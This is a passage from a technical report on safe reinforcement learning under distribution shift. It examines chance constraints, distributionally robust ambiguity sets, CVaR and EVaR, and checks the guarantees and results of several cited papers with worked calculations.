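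The experiments measured the return and the share of time steps with a violation over 100 episodes for each of three training runs. The combined method, which also penalises costly actions during training, balanced return and violations better than the alternatives. But the results for the changed robots appear only as points in a graph, so readers cannot reliably calculate the factor by which return or violations changed.

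These violations were not rare. In the tables of an additional experiment, RCPO, the algorithm that the shield supplements, violated the limit in 0.6 to 2.5% of steps, although it was trained with a cost limit of zero. If the episodes lasted 1,000 steps, that is 6 to 25 unsafe steps per episode. The shield did not help consistently. In one button-pressing task, RCPO was unsafe in 1.7% of steps without the shield and in 1.6 to 2.4% with it, depending on how many candidate actions the shield examined. Much of this variation may be chance, since there were only three training runs.

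The shield's guarantee is of the same order. It sets its safety margin by *conformal prediction*, which uses the size of the model's recent errors to choose a margin that future errors should rarely exceed. If errors exceed it with probability δ, and the shield finds no acceptable action in a fraction ε of steps, then the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε (1 − δ).

Kwon and colleagues set δ to 2%. Even if an acceptable action always exists, the bound permits 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. If no acceptable action exists in 5% of steps, the bound rises to 6.9%. A guarantee at this level can limit frequent violations, but it cannot establish a rate as low as one in 10,000 steps. After an abrupt shift, the recent errors also take time to reflect the new dynamics.

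### A car in changing traffic

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) simulated a car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change. The controller adjusts its safety rules to present and predicted conditions, for instance by keeping a larger gap in dense traffic. It becomes more cautious if it predicts that conditions will change faster than it has recently been able to adapt. It also divides the remaining allowance for total cost among the remaining steps and blocks actions that would exceed their share.

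The table shows the results under the strongest changes, from 30 runs with 10 random seeds. A violation is a time step at which the car breaks a safety rule.

| Controller | Unsafe time steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The adaptive constraints led to two thirds fewer violations and 8% less reward than the fixed ones. Both figures compare controllers under the same conditions. The table omits the results for unchanging traffic, which appear only in graphs, so it cannot be used to calculate how much the shift itself increased violations.

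The controller read the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the noise level directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them. The reported standard deviation of the 1.55 violations is only 0.01, but whole-number counts with that average must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. Each run's value must therefore be an average over several episodes, so we can infer little from the spread about how much a single journey may vary.

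### How rare the measured violations were

The table compares these studies with two from earlier sections that used larger or more controlled tests.

| Study | Change | Safety measure | Frequency before the change | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, diabetes | Other patients | Share of time out of range | 11–17%, without PCPO | 3 training runs, 9 unseen patients per group |
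| Kwon and colleagues, robots | Gravity, mass, friction and others; more obstacles | Share of unsafe steps | 0.6–2.5% for RCPO in an additional experiment | 100 episodes for each of 3 training runs |
| Tomashevskiy | Traffic and sensor noise | Number of unsafe steps | Only in graphs | 30 runs |
| GS and colleagues, car | Mass, friction, delay, noise | Share of episodes with total cost above 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 episodes per setting |
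| Liu and colleagues | False readings | Average cost per episode | Cost of 0–4.6 | 250 episodes per task |

Only GS and colleagues report a per-episode violation probability before and after several modest changes. With 10,000 episodes, they can estimate a probability of 3.0% to within about 0.3 percentage points. This is precise enough to show that the sensor noise made the car less safe, but not to confirm that a delay made it slightly safer, because a fall of 0.4 percentage points could be due to chance.

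None of the five studies reports a nominal violation probability below 1 in 100 per episode. Support for the prediction that small shifts multiply the probability of rarer violations by larger factors therefore comes mainly from theory and from calculations like those for the lane-keeping vehicle. For a policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes, directly testing for a fivefold rise would take about 30,000 episodes in each environment, three times as many as GS and colleagues ran per setting.

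## Chance constraints and the tighter risk level a shift demands

Since nobody can drive enough journeys to measure a rare violation in every environment a vehicle may meet, engineers can instead write the safety requirement so that it leaves room for a shift. The most direct requirement is a chance constraint, which caps the violation probability at a risk level ε. (All numbers without a source in this section are calculations for this report.)

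### Individual, joint and per-episode constraints

An *individual* chance constraint concerns a single limit. For the lane-keeping vehicle, it might require that x(t) exceeds 4 with probability at most ε at each time step. A *joint* chance constraint covers several limits at once, so the probability of crossing either the left or right limit must be at most ε. A *per-episode* chance constraint is a joint constraint over all the time steps of an episode. Chen and Paternain call this (1−δ)-safety, where δ is the risk level.

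The same ε is much stricter in some of these versions than in others. The nominal vehicle is beyond its right-hand limit in 32 steps per million and beyond one limit or the other in 63, but 4.1% of its 1,000-step episodes contain a violation. Constraining each limit separately also doesn't determine the probability of crossing at least one. If a robot has ten limits and a 1% chance of crossing each, its chance of crossing at least one is 1% if the violations always coincide, 9.6% if they are independent and 10% if they never coincide.

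A per-episode chance constraint sets the allowed share of journeys with a violation, which a limit on expected cost does not. But the chance constraint ignores severity, as the comparison of the line-toucher and the road-leaver showed, and it doesn't count any violations after the first in an episode.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows that a controller optimised under a joint chance constraint may fail on purpose in the episodes where failure is allowed, because this lowers the cost. In four test environments, the standard controllers had an average cost of 0.7 to 1.0 in unsafe episodes and 9 to 16 in safe ones. These averages imply that about 40% of the episodes were unsafe.

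The paper's remedy is to optimise only the cost of episodes that satisfy the constraint, so the controller gains nothing from failing. The average cost of unsafe episodes then rose to between 4 and 7, and the cost of safe episodes fell by 1 to 24%. Those figures are for controllers computed by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task. With reinforcement learning on the same problem, the cost of safe episodes fell in only one of the four environments.

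### Training on a yes-or-no outcome

Whether an episode contains a violation is a yes-or-no outcome, so a small change in one trajectory usually leaves it the same. A learning algorithm cannot follow its slope. It can, however, follow the slope of the violation probability, because changing the policy changes how often each trajectory occurs:

∇ P(violation) = E[ 1(violation) × Σ ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t)) ].

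Here 1(violation) is 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The formula needs no model of the environment and is exact on average. But if one episode in 1,000 contains a violation, a batch of 1,000 contains one useful example on average, so the estimate varies widely from batch to batch.

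*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses such a gradient, then estimates the finished policy's violation probabilities on fresh trajectories. It accepts the policy only if the upper confidence bound on each probability is within the allowed level. Otherwise it leaves the case unresolved. For a level of 1 in 1,000, acceptance again takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

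Chen and Paternain reduce the variance by rewarding short stretches of safe behaviour. At each step, the policy earns a bonus if it has been safe for the last N + 1 steps. With N = 0, the bonus depends on single steps, as in an ordinary constrained MDP. If N covers the whole episode, the bonus depends on whether the entire episode was safe. The bonus increases whenever fewer episodes than required are free of violations.

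Chen and Paternain also prove that a policy is (1−δ)-safe if the expected number of unsafe stretches is at most δ. This condition can be very strict, since with N = 5 a single unsafe step in the middle of an episode makes six overlapping stretches unsafe. Their algorithm avoids this problem by adjusting the bonus based on whole episodes.

They compared the three versions on 200-step tasks, where the target was for 95% of episodes to be violation-free. Each cell gives the return and the share of violation-free episodes.

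| Task | Single steps | Six-step stretches | Whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374, 60% | 380, 87% | 3, 61% |
| Ball, circle | 103, 63% | 143, 84% | 18, 81% |
| Ball, reach | 0.93, 66% | 1.48, 80% | −0.66, 76% |
| Car, run | 241, 56% | 230, 88% | 71, 87% |
| Car, circle | 55, 75% | 64, 82% | 27, 96% |
| Car, reach | 1.18, 89% | 1.69, 88% | 0.01, 97% |

Six-step stretches gave the best compromise in most tasks. But only two of the 18 results reached 95%, both with whole-episode training and a low return. Most of these policies therefore violated their chance constraint in their training environment, before any shift.

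### From one distribution to an ambiguity set

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation only under the nominal distribution, which is why gusts 10% stronger could quadruple the violations of the vehicle with the optimised speed. Jiang and Guan (2013) also note in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* that the true distribution is usually unknown, and that a solution based on an assumed one can be biased.

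A *distributionally robust* chance constraint requires that

P(violation) ≤ ε for every distribution P in an ambiguity set.

The choice of the set of distributions determines how cautious the policy has to be. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) describe the two extremes in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The constraint is an ordinary chance constraint if the set contains only the true distribution. If the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the limit has to hold for every outcome, however improbable.

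Early ambiguity sets contained all distributions with a given mean and variance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that very different distributions can share these values, so the sets include implausible ones. For the lane-keeping vehicle, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, such a set allows a violation probability of 1 in 16 per step, compared with 1 in 16,000 under the normal distribution. Since about 2013, researchers have more often used sets of all distributions within some distance of a nominal one.

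### The perturbed risk level

For several measures of distance, an engineer can enforce the robust constraint by applying an ordinary chance constraint to the nominal distribution with a stricter risk level, called the perturbed risk level. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) notes that the robust problem is then almost as easy to solve as the ordinary one.

Let p be the nominal violation probability and q the probability after the shift. One way to raise p to q is to multiply the probability of every violating outcome by q/p and that of every other outcome by (1 − q)/(1 − p). No other change that reaches q is closer to the nominal distribution under these distances. The highest possible q therefore depends only on p and the size of the set, not on the kind of violation.

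Besides total variation distance, engineers use relative entropy, usually called *KL divergence*. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of (likelihood ratio − 1)² over the nominal distribution, so it penalises large ratios more heavily than either of those. A fourth kind of set contains the distributions whose likelihood ratio is at most M for every outcome.

| Ambiguity set | Highest q for a nominal p | Nominal level that guarantees ε |
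|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most d | p + d | ε − d |
| KL divergence at most d | solve q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = d for q > p | solve the same equation for p < ε, with q = ε |
| Chi-squared at most d | p + √(d p (1 − p)) | [2ε + d − √(d² + 4dε(1 − ε))] / (2 + 2d) |
| Likelihood ratio at most M | M p | ε / M |

The handbook gives the total variation rule as ε − d/2 because its distance d ranges from 0 to 2. If d/2 is larger than ε, the nominal level is negative and no policy can qualify. The KL rule has no closed-form solution, but a simple one-dimensional search can solve the equation.

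### A small KL divergence and a rare event

With a KL divergence of 0.01, the probability of an event can rise from a nominal 1 in 10,000 to about 38 in 10,000. In the equation, the first term is 0.00376 × ln(37.6) = 0.0136 and the second is −0.0036, which add up to 0.01. The distribution that produces this increase makes every violating outcome 38 times as likely and every other outcome only 0.4% less likely.

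Guaranteeing a given level is far more expensive. When the nominal level p is much smaller than ε, the equation simplifies to

p ≈ ε × exp(−1 − d/ε).

For ε = 1 in 1,000 and d = 0.01, the exponent is −11, so the nominal violation probability has to be about 1.7 in 100 million, or 60,000 times smaller than the required level. The tightening depends on the ratio of the divergence to ε, and the divergence, though tiny, is ten times as large as ε.

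Moving the mean of a normal distribution by 0.14 standard deviations produces the same divergence of 0.01. The table compares the shifted distribution with the worst distribution in several sets, each of which is just large enough to contain the shifted one. Probabilities are per million.

| | Size of set | A nominal 100 can rise to | Nominal level that guarantees 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean shift itself | – | 173 | 616 |
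| Chi-squared | 0.020 | 1,520 | 45 |
| KL divergence | 0.010 | 3,760 | 0.017 |
| Total variation | 0.056 | 56,500 | none |

The mean shift multiplies the probability of the rare event by 1.7, while the KL set allows it to grow by a factor of up to 38. Both numbers are correct. The KL factor is larger because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set, including one that, like the intermittent fault described earlier, changes almost nothing except the frequency of violations. A steady crosswind cannot have this effect. An engineer who knows that only crosswinds are possible but uses the KL set will therefore choose a stricter risk level than necessary, to guard against faults that will not happen.

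For a normal distribution, the stricter level means the limit has to be 5.5 standard deviations away instead of 3.1, which may still be practical. At lower risk levels, the required margin becomes impractical. The lane-keeping vehicle is allowed to violate its limit in 100 steps per million, and with the same divergence of 0.01, its nominal level would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁸. It would have to slow to 27% of its nominal speed, and its return would drop from 101.8 to 27. Protecting against the mean shift alone would lower its return by one point.

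At high risk levels, by contrast, a KL set requires little tightening. If 20% of episodes may violate the limit, a divergence of 0.01 lowers the nominal level only to 15%. Tests at such levels are therefore weak evidence of how much average return the method loses when violations have to be rare.

### Why bounding the likelihood ratio is cheaper

Engineers often do not know how large the ambiguity set should be but can list the environments they expect. For example, the vehicle's position might follow one of 25 normal distributions, with mean −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 0.2 and standard deviation 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. The probability that it exceeds a limit on the right should be at most 1%. The nominal model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.1, and each ambiguity set is just large enough to contain all 25 distributions.

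| Measure | Size of set | Nominal level that guarantees 0.01 | Required distance from the middle to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 1.42 | 0.0070 | 2.70 |
| Chi-squared | 0.16 | 0.00056 | 3.58 |
| KL divergence | 0.10 | 0.0000002 | 5.60 |
| Total variation | 0.17 | none | – |

Checking the 25 distributions one by one shows that a distance of 2.53 would be enough. The likelihood-ratio set gives a distance close to this. The other sets are much more cautious than necessary because they measure the shift as an average over all outcomes. The 25 distributions differ mostly in the middle, where the vehicle is nearly always safe, but in the worst distribution in the set, the entire allowed shift can go toward making violations more likely. A chi-squared set limits this somewhat by squaring the likelihood ratio. A bound on the ratio itself prevents it, because no outcome can become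 more than 1.42 times as likely.

In return, the nominal model must have the widest tail. If its standard deviation were 1.0, the same as the widest of the 25, a shift of the mean by 0.2 would make the likelihood ratio grow without limit along the tail, and no finite M would exist. The engineer therefore has to train and check the vehicle in rougher conditions than it is likely to meet. These conditions provide most of the protection here, because even with the unadjusted level of 0.01, the wider nominal model would put the limit at 2.56, which is enough for all 25.

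Of these measures, only total variation can cover an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model. If a simulator contains no gusts, for example, every gust has an infinite likelihood ratio.

### Wasserstein sets and physical margins

A Wasserstein set contains the distributions reachable by moving outcomes a limited distance, so these distributions can include outcomes that the simulator never produces. The two versions of the set have very different consequences for rare events.

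In one version, no outcome may move by more than r. The robust constraint then becomes an ordinary chance constraint at the original risk level, with the limit moved inwards by r. If r is 2 centimetres, the vehicle has to stay within 78 centimetres of the middle instead of 80. The nominal vehicle already meets this constraint, violating the stricter limit 96 times per million steps. The vehicle with the optimised speed lacks this margin, and gaining it would reduce its return by 2.5%.

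The other version limits only the average distance that outcomes move. In the worst distribution, nearly all outcomes stay where they are and the few closest to the limit move across it. To keep the violation probability at or below ε, the closest fraction ε of outcomes must be at least r/ε from the limit on average, counting outcomes already beyond it as zero. With r = 0.1 millimetres and ε = 1 in 10,000, that average must be at least one metre. The middle is only 80 centimetres from the limit, so no policy can meet the requirement.

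The fixed margin has a weakness too. It would be too small if it were based on typical errors, because a shift can move extreme outcomes further than ordinary ones. If the vehicle's deviations all grow by 10%, an average deviation grows by 1.6 centimetres, but one that ends up at the limit has grown by 7 centimetres.

*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) converts the constraint exactly into a mixed-integer conic program when the nominal distribution consists of recorded data. Such a program includes yes-or-no variables and can take a long time to solve. The result covers individual constraints, and joint constraints in which the uncertainty affects only the limits.

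### Small shifts over a long episode

A per-episode constraint needs an ambiguity set over whole episodes, and a shift that is small at every step can be large over an episode. For example, the side wind pushes the vehicle 0.05 units per step and eventually holds it half a unit off centre. It moves the mean of the noise by 0.11 standard deviations at each step, a KL divergence of only 0.0066, but over 1,000 steps these divergences add up to 6.6.

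A KL set of that size gives no protection, because the nominal vehicle has a violation in 4.1% of episodes and any divergence above ln(1/0.041) = 3.2 allows a distribution in which every episode has one. The wind actually makes violations 3.7 times as frequent per step. Likelihood ratios accumulate even faster, so a bound of 1.01 per step becomes about 21,000 per episode. Engineers can avoid much of this looseness by placing the ambiguity set around the transitions at each step, which leads to the robust constrained MDP.

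### Uncertain costs in a Markov decision process

Researchers have applied distributionally robust chance constraints to Markov decision processes only in restricted forms. Xia, Liu and Lisser (2023), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence*, assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly and only the rewards and costs are uncertain. Their approach covers a rise in repair prices, for example, but not a change in friction.

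With normally distributed costs, the KL rule requires a larger margin between the average total cost and its limit. In the paper's test, an operator decides at each age of a machine whether to repair it. The running cost and the cost of faulty products must each stay within a limit with a probability of at least 80%. If the cost distributions are known exactly, this requires a margin of 0.84 standard deviations. Allowing for a KL divergence of 0.01, the smallest tested, raises the margin to 1.05 standard deviations, and allowing for 0.5, the largest, raises it to 2.46.

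If the two costs are independent, requiring each to stay within its limit 80% of the time can leave both within their limits only 64% of the time. Xia and colleagues therefore also solve a joint version, in which the product of the two probabilities must be at least 80%. They alternate between improving the policy and adjusting how the allowed risk is split between the two limits, which finds a good solution but not always the best one. They tested the joint version only with divergences of up to 0.0001.

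The results show how often the operator should repair the machine at each age, and these frequencies stabilize as the divergence shrinks. The results do not include violation rates under changed costs, so the test shows that the method can be computed, but not how well it protects against a shift.

### A car and a human driver at a crossing

In *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of caution reduces performance. Model predictive control plans a sequence of actions by simulating their consequences. In their example, an automated car and a human driver approach a crossing, each 15 metres away and travelling at 20 kilometres per hour. At each step, the human either brakes or drives on, with probabilities that depend on how soon the two vehicles will arrive. The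 car learns these probabilities from examples and must keep its distance throughout the plan with at least 90% probability.

To make this joint constraint smooth enough for an optimiser, Börve and colleagues bound it twice. They first use Boole's inequality to replace the probability of any violation with the expected number of violations. They then replace each yes-or-no violation with an S-shaped curve that lies above it, so near misses count as partial violations. Both steps make the planner more cautious than the constraint requires.

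They place a KL set around the learned probabilities, with a size that depends on the number of examples. They compare this planner with one that guards against every possible human decision and one that uses the true probabilities.

| Planner | Examples | Expected cost | Car crosses first | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against every decision | – | 188.6 | 1.7% | 0% |
| KL set | 1,000 | 45.3 | 50.0% | about 0% |
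| KL set | 1 million | 30.5 | 50.3% | 0.12% |
| KL set | 1 billion | 24.4 | 55.9% | 1.22% |
| Knows the true probabilities | – | 18.9 | 58.8% | 2.92% |

The KL set removed about three quarters of the penalty for guarding against everything, even with 1,000 examples. But the planner that knew the true probabilities used less than a third of its 10% risk allowance, probably because of the two cautious approximations. The KL planners used even less of theirs.

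The guarantee behind the set is weaker than it appears from the table. With this example's constants, the formula for the lower bound on the chance that the set contains the true probabilities gives a negative number for 1,000 examples, so there is no guarantee at that size. If the underlying error bound holds with 95% confidence, the chance is at least 67% for a million examples and at least 90% for a billion. Börve and colleagues suspect that their bounds are too conservative.

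Their set also shrinks as examples accumulate. Kuhn and colleagues count this as an advantage of sets built around data, and it is one if the only problem is a lack of data. But even a billion recordings from one city do not show how drivers behave in another, and the more of them the planner had, the smaller the set would be. To cover a shift, an engineer has to choose the set's size from what is known about the new environment. Börve and colleagues drew the examples and calculated the results from the same probabilities, so their violation rates apply to a human driver whose behavior has not changed.

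## Conditional value-at-risk and the shifts it covers

Unlike a chance constraint, a limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) depends on how severe violations are. If the limit holds in the nominal environment, it also limits the expected cost in a whole set of shifted environments. (All numbers without a source in this section are calculations for this report.)

### A ten-outcome example

Suppose ten equally likely episodes have total costs of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 30. The expected cost is 5.1.

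*Value-at-risk*, or VaR, is the smallest cost that an episode exceeds with probability at most α. For α = 0.2 it is 5, because only two of the ten episodes have a higher cost. Requiring VaR to be at most ℓ is equivalent to requiring the probability of a cost above ℓ to be at most α, which is a chance constraint.

CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and here it is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. If the worst episode cost 300 instead of 30, VaR would still be 5, but CVaR would rise to 155. An episode on the edge of the tail is counted in part. At α = 0.25 the tail holds two and a half episodes, so CVaR is (30 + 10 + 0.5 × 5) / 2.5 = 17. At α = 1 CVaR equals the expected cost, and as α approaches zero it approaches the largest possible cost.

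Low returns are bad, so CVaR here is the average of the lowest fraction α of returns. Some papers instead use α for the fraction outside the tail, and this report converts their values to match.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, published in 2000, gives CVaR without first finding the tail:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + (1/α) E[ max(Z − w, 0) ] }.

With the ten costs and α = 0.2, w = 0 gives 25.5, w = 5 gives 5 + 3/0.2 = 20, and w = 30 gives 30. The minimum is 20, and VaR is one of the values of w that give this minimum. The formula suits reinforcement learning because it contains only an ordinary average, so an algorithm can adjust w and the policy together.

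### A worst case over shifted distributions

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, start from a second formula for the same quantity, called its dual:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over ξ of E[ ξ Z ], subject to 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ is a likelihood ratio. CVaR is therefore the highest expected cost under any distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as probable as it was originally. In the example with α = 0.2, each episode's probability can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The worst distribution assigns 0.5 to each of the two episodes with the highest costs, and its expected cost is again 20.

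If the CVaR of the total cost is at most d in the nominal environment, the expected cost is at most d in every shifted environment whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.1, the guarantee covers any change that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely. The ε/M rule for chance constraints covers the same set of shifts, with M = 1/α. An engineer can enforce the limit without simulating a shifted environment.

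Guaranteeing that CVaR itself stays low after a shift requires a low average over a smaller fraction of the worst nominal episodes, because the two ratios multiply. If the shift has a ratio of at most 5, the average of the worst 10% of episodes after the shift is at most the nominal average of the worst 2%.

### Violations without degrees

Suppose the cost is 1 if an episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and that the violation probability p is at most α. The worst fraction α of episodes then contains all the violations, and

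CVaR_α = p / α.

A limit of d on CVaR is the same as a limit of αd on p. With α = 0.05 and d = 0.02, at most 1 episode in 1,000 may contain a violation. An engineer could have written this directly as a chance constraint. If p is larger than α, CVaR equals 1, so small improvements in the policy do not change it.

CVaR adds information only when some violations are worse than others. The line-toucher and the road-leaver, the two invented driving policies compared earlier, show the difference:

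| Policy | Violation probability per episode | Expected cost | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-toucher | 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Road-leaver | 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 50 |

Expected cost rates the road-leaver 2.5 times as bad, and CVaR at α = 0.01 rates it 50 times as bad.

CVaR can also measure how far the lane-keeping vehicle strays. Suppose its average deviation over the worst 100 steps per million must be at most 4. At the nominal speed that average is 4.12, so the vehicle has to drive 3% slower. Its return is then 96.1, compared with 101.8 under a chance constraint of 100 violations per million. But violations fall to 38 per million and stay below 100 unless the gusts grow by more than 5.9%.

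A chance constraint of 38 per million would have produced the same policy, because all the normal distributions in this example have the same shape. If the deviation had a power-law tail of index 3, CVaR would be 1.5 times VaR, and the constraint would leave room for the scale to grow by 50%. A CVaR constraint therefore requires a wider margin when the tail is heavy, although an increase in scale multiplies violations more when the tail is light.

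### A budget for the whole episode

The limit of 1/α applies to the probability ratio of a complete trajectory, which is the product of the ratios at each step. With α = 0.01, that product can be at most 100. If the ratio is the same at each of 1,000 steps, it can be at most 100^(1/1000), or about 1.0046, per step.

Chow and colleagues describe this as a budget. An adversary may change the transition probabilities at every step, but along every trajectory the product of the changes must not exceed 1/α. They state that the highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals CVaR. The equality holds if the changes may depend on the whole history. If they may depend only on the current state, the worst case can be milder, and CVaR is an upper bound on the expected cost. The budget is much less pessimistic than allowing the worst change at every step, as some robust constrained MDPs do.

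Even mild disturbances exceed this budget. The steady side wind that holds the lane-keeping vehicle half a unit off centre makes a typical windy trajectory of 1,000 steps about 700 times as probable as it was without wind. For gusts 10% stronger, the typical ratio is about 16,000. That ratio has no upper bound, so no positive α strictly covers the stronger gusts.

The condition on trajectories is sufficient but not necessary. CVaR depends only on the distribution of the total cost, so only the likelihood ratio of that cost has to stay below 1/α. If the cost records only whether a violation happened, the relevant ratio is the violation factor, which is less than 4 for the side wind. A tail fraction of 0.25 would then be small enough.

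An engineer who knows the violation factor can therefore choose α easily. Otherwise, the engineer can use the trajectory ratio, which requires no violation data but may lead to a far smaller α than the shift requires.

### Outcomes the nominal environment never produces

CVaR, like every guarantee based on a bounded likelihood ratio, does not cover outcomes that are impossible in the nominal environment. In a deterministic simulator, every episode from the same start has the same cost. CVaR equals that cost at every α, so constraining it gives no more protection than constraining the average.

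The same problem can arise with false sensor readings. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, a false reading can make it take an action there that it would never take in the nominal environment. CVaR covers the result only if random disturbances in the nominal environment could have taken the vehicle to the same places.

A policy trained on CVaR may still cope with such changes. Chow and colleagues simulated a robotic vehicle crossing a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. They planned one policy to minimise expected cost and another to minimise CVaR at α = 0.11, then moved each obstacle by one cell with 50% probability. In 400 runs on 20 altered maps, the expected-cost policy failed over 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times.

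The guarantee does not cover this change, because on the original map the vehicle cannot collide in a cell without an obstacle. The CVaR policy probably did better because planning for random moves kept it further from obstacles. The paper gives no failure counts for the original map, so the violation factor is unknown.

The safer CVaR policy also took a longer detour than the published costs suggest. Its successful runs had an average cost of 18.88, compared with 18.14 for the other policy, a difference of 4%. These must be discounted costs, since every move costs 1 and the destination is 48 moves away. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the difference corresponds to roughly ten extra moves, or about a fifth of the route.

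### An error in the planning method

Chow and colleagues adapted dynamic programming to find the CVaR policy. Their method adds to the state a number y, which starts at α and tracks the adversary's remaining budget. If the adversary doubles the probability of a transition, y doubles and the remaining ratio 1/y halves. The planner works backwards through all combinations of state and y. Later researchers reused this method widely.

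Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it can give the wrong answer. In their counterexample, the system starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state always gives a reward of 10. In the other, the policy can either accept a reward of 0 or gamble, with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. The aim is to maximise the average of the worst half of the outcomes.

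A policy that never gambles gets 0 half the time and 10 half the time, so its worst half averages 0. For a policy that gambles, the worst half consists of all the −50 outcomes, which have a total probability of 20%, and part of the outcomes of 10:

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best possible value is therefore 0, even with random choice between the two actions, but the dynamic program returns 4.

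The error comes from the order in which the adversary and the planner choose. CVaR takes a fixed policy and finds the worst distribution for it. The adversary would put all the weight on the state with the choice if the policy never gambles, but only 40% if it does. The dynamic program instead makes the adversary commit to one weight before the planner chooses an action. Its best choice is 60%, at which both actions are worth 4. Since the actions tie, the planner may choose the gamble, whose true value is −14.

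A finer grid of values for y does not fix the error. The error is also dangerous, because the method can report a better worst case than any policy can achieve.

Much of the theory still holds. The recursion is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and the dual formula does not depend on the recursion. The counts from the grid experiment are also valid because they come from simulated runs, though the CVaR policy tested may not have been the best one.

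Hau and colleagues note that methods that add the reward accumulated so far to the state, instead of a risk level, do not have this error. They also prove that a similar recursion on risk levels works for VaR, for both evaluating and optimising policies. VaR involves a maximum over ways of splitting the risk, which can be swapped with the maximum over policies without changing the result. CVaR involves a minimum over the splits instead, and swapping it with the maximum over policies can change the result.

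### Entropic value-at-risk

*Entropic value-at-risk*, or EVaR, replaces the limit on the likelihood ratio with a limit on KL divergence. For a cost Z,

EVaR_α(Z) = min over β > 0 of (1/β) ln( E[exp(βZ)] / α ).

The exponential gives high costs more weight. EVaR is also the highest expected cost over all distributions whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most ln(1/α). Every distribution with a likelihood ratio of at most 1/α satisfies this condition, so EVaR is never lower than CVaR. For the ten costs with α = 0.2, EVaR is 26.4 and CVaR is 20.

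The gap is much larger for rare violations. If the nominal violation probability is 1 in 1,000 and α = 0.01, CVaR guards against a rise to 10%, while EVaR guards against a rise to about 75%. A constraint on EVaR is therefore far more restrictive, for the same reason that a KL set tightens a chance constraint so much.

Hau and colleagues found a more serious error in a published dynamic program for EVaR. The program overestimates the value of even a fixed policy. They derived a correct recursion for evaluating a policy, but like the recursion for CVaR, it fails when used to optimise one.

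### The tail of the return

The best-known CVaR algorithms for simulated robots apply CVaR to the return, not to a safety cost. Whether this reduces violations depends on how much a violation lowers the return.

In the earlier example, where a violation reduced the return from 100 to 0, a rise from 1 to 5 violations per 1,000 episodes hardly changed the expected return. If returns without a violation have a standard deviation of 10, the same rise lowers the average of the worst 1% of returns from 66 to 36. If violations do not affect the return, that average is 73 at both rates. In tasks that reward speed and assign a separate cost to speeding, the slowest and safest episodes may even have the worst returns.

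CPPO, the algorithm of Ying and colleagues, maximises the expected return while keeping the average of the lowest fraction α of returns above a threshold. It uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to penalise each episode whose return D is below a level η, in proportion to (η − D)/α. After each round of training, it resets the threshold according to the worst returns just observed, because a fixed threshold would become too easy to meet as the policy improved.

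Ying and colleagues prove a lower bound on what remains of the expected return. If J is the best unconstrained return and M the largest possible one, the constrained policy earns at least

(J − (1 − α) M) / α.

With J = 90 and M = 100, the bound guarantees 80 for α = 0.5 but only 0 for α = 0.1. It is therefore too weak to be useful at the small tail fractions that matter for safety.

Ying and colleagues tested CPPO with changed robot masses and, separately, with random or adversarial observation noise. CPPO generally kept a higher average return than the other algorithms, most clearly for the swimming and hopping robots, but they did not measure safety violations or state the value of α. PG-CMDP, an earlier CVaR method, was one of the two algorithms that held steady by learning very little, so a CVaR objective alone does not ensure a useful policy.

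Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) later reran CPPO in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The table compares average returns in the unchanged environment for the three robots that appear in both papers.

| Robot | Ying and colleagues: PPO, CPPO | Foffano and colleagues: PPO, CPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,726, 3,145 | 2,999, 2,596 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,245, 3,681 | 2,408, 2,173 |
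| Walker | 2,946, 3,194 | 1,894, 2,164 |

CPPO outperformed ordinary PPO on all three robots in the original tests but on only one in the later ones. None of the six differences is larger than 1.5 times its standard error, so they could all be due to chance.

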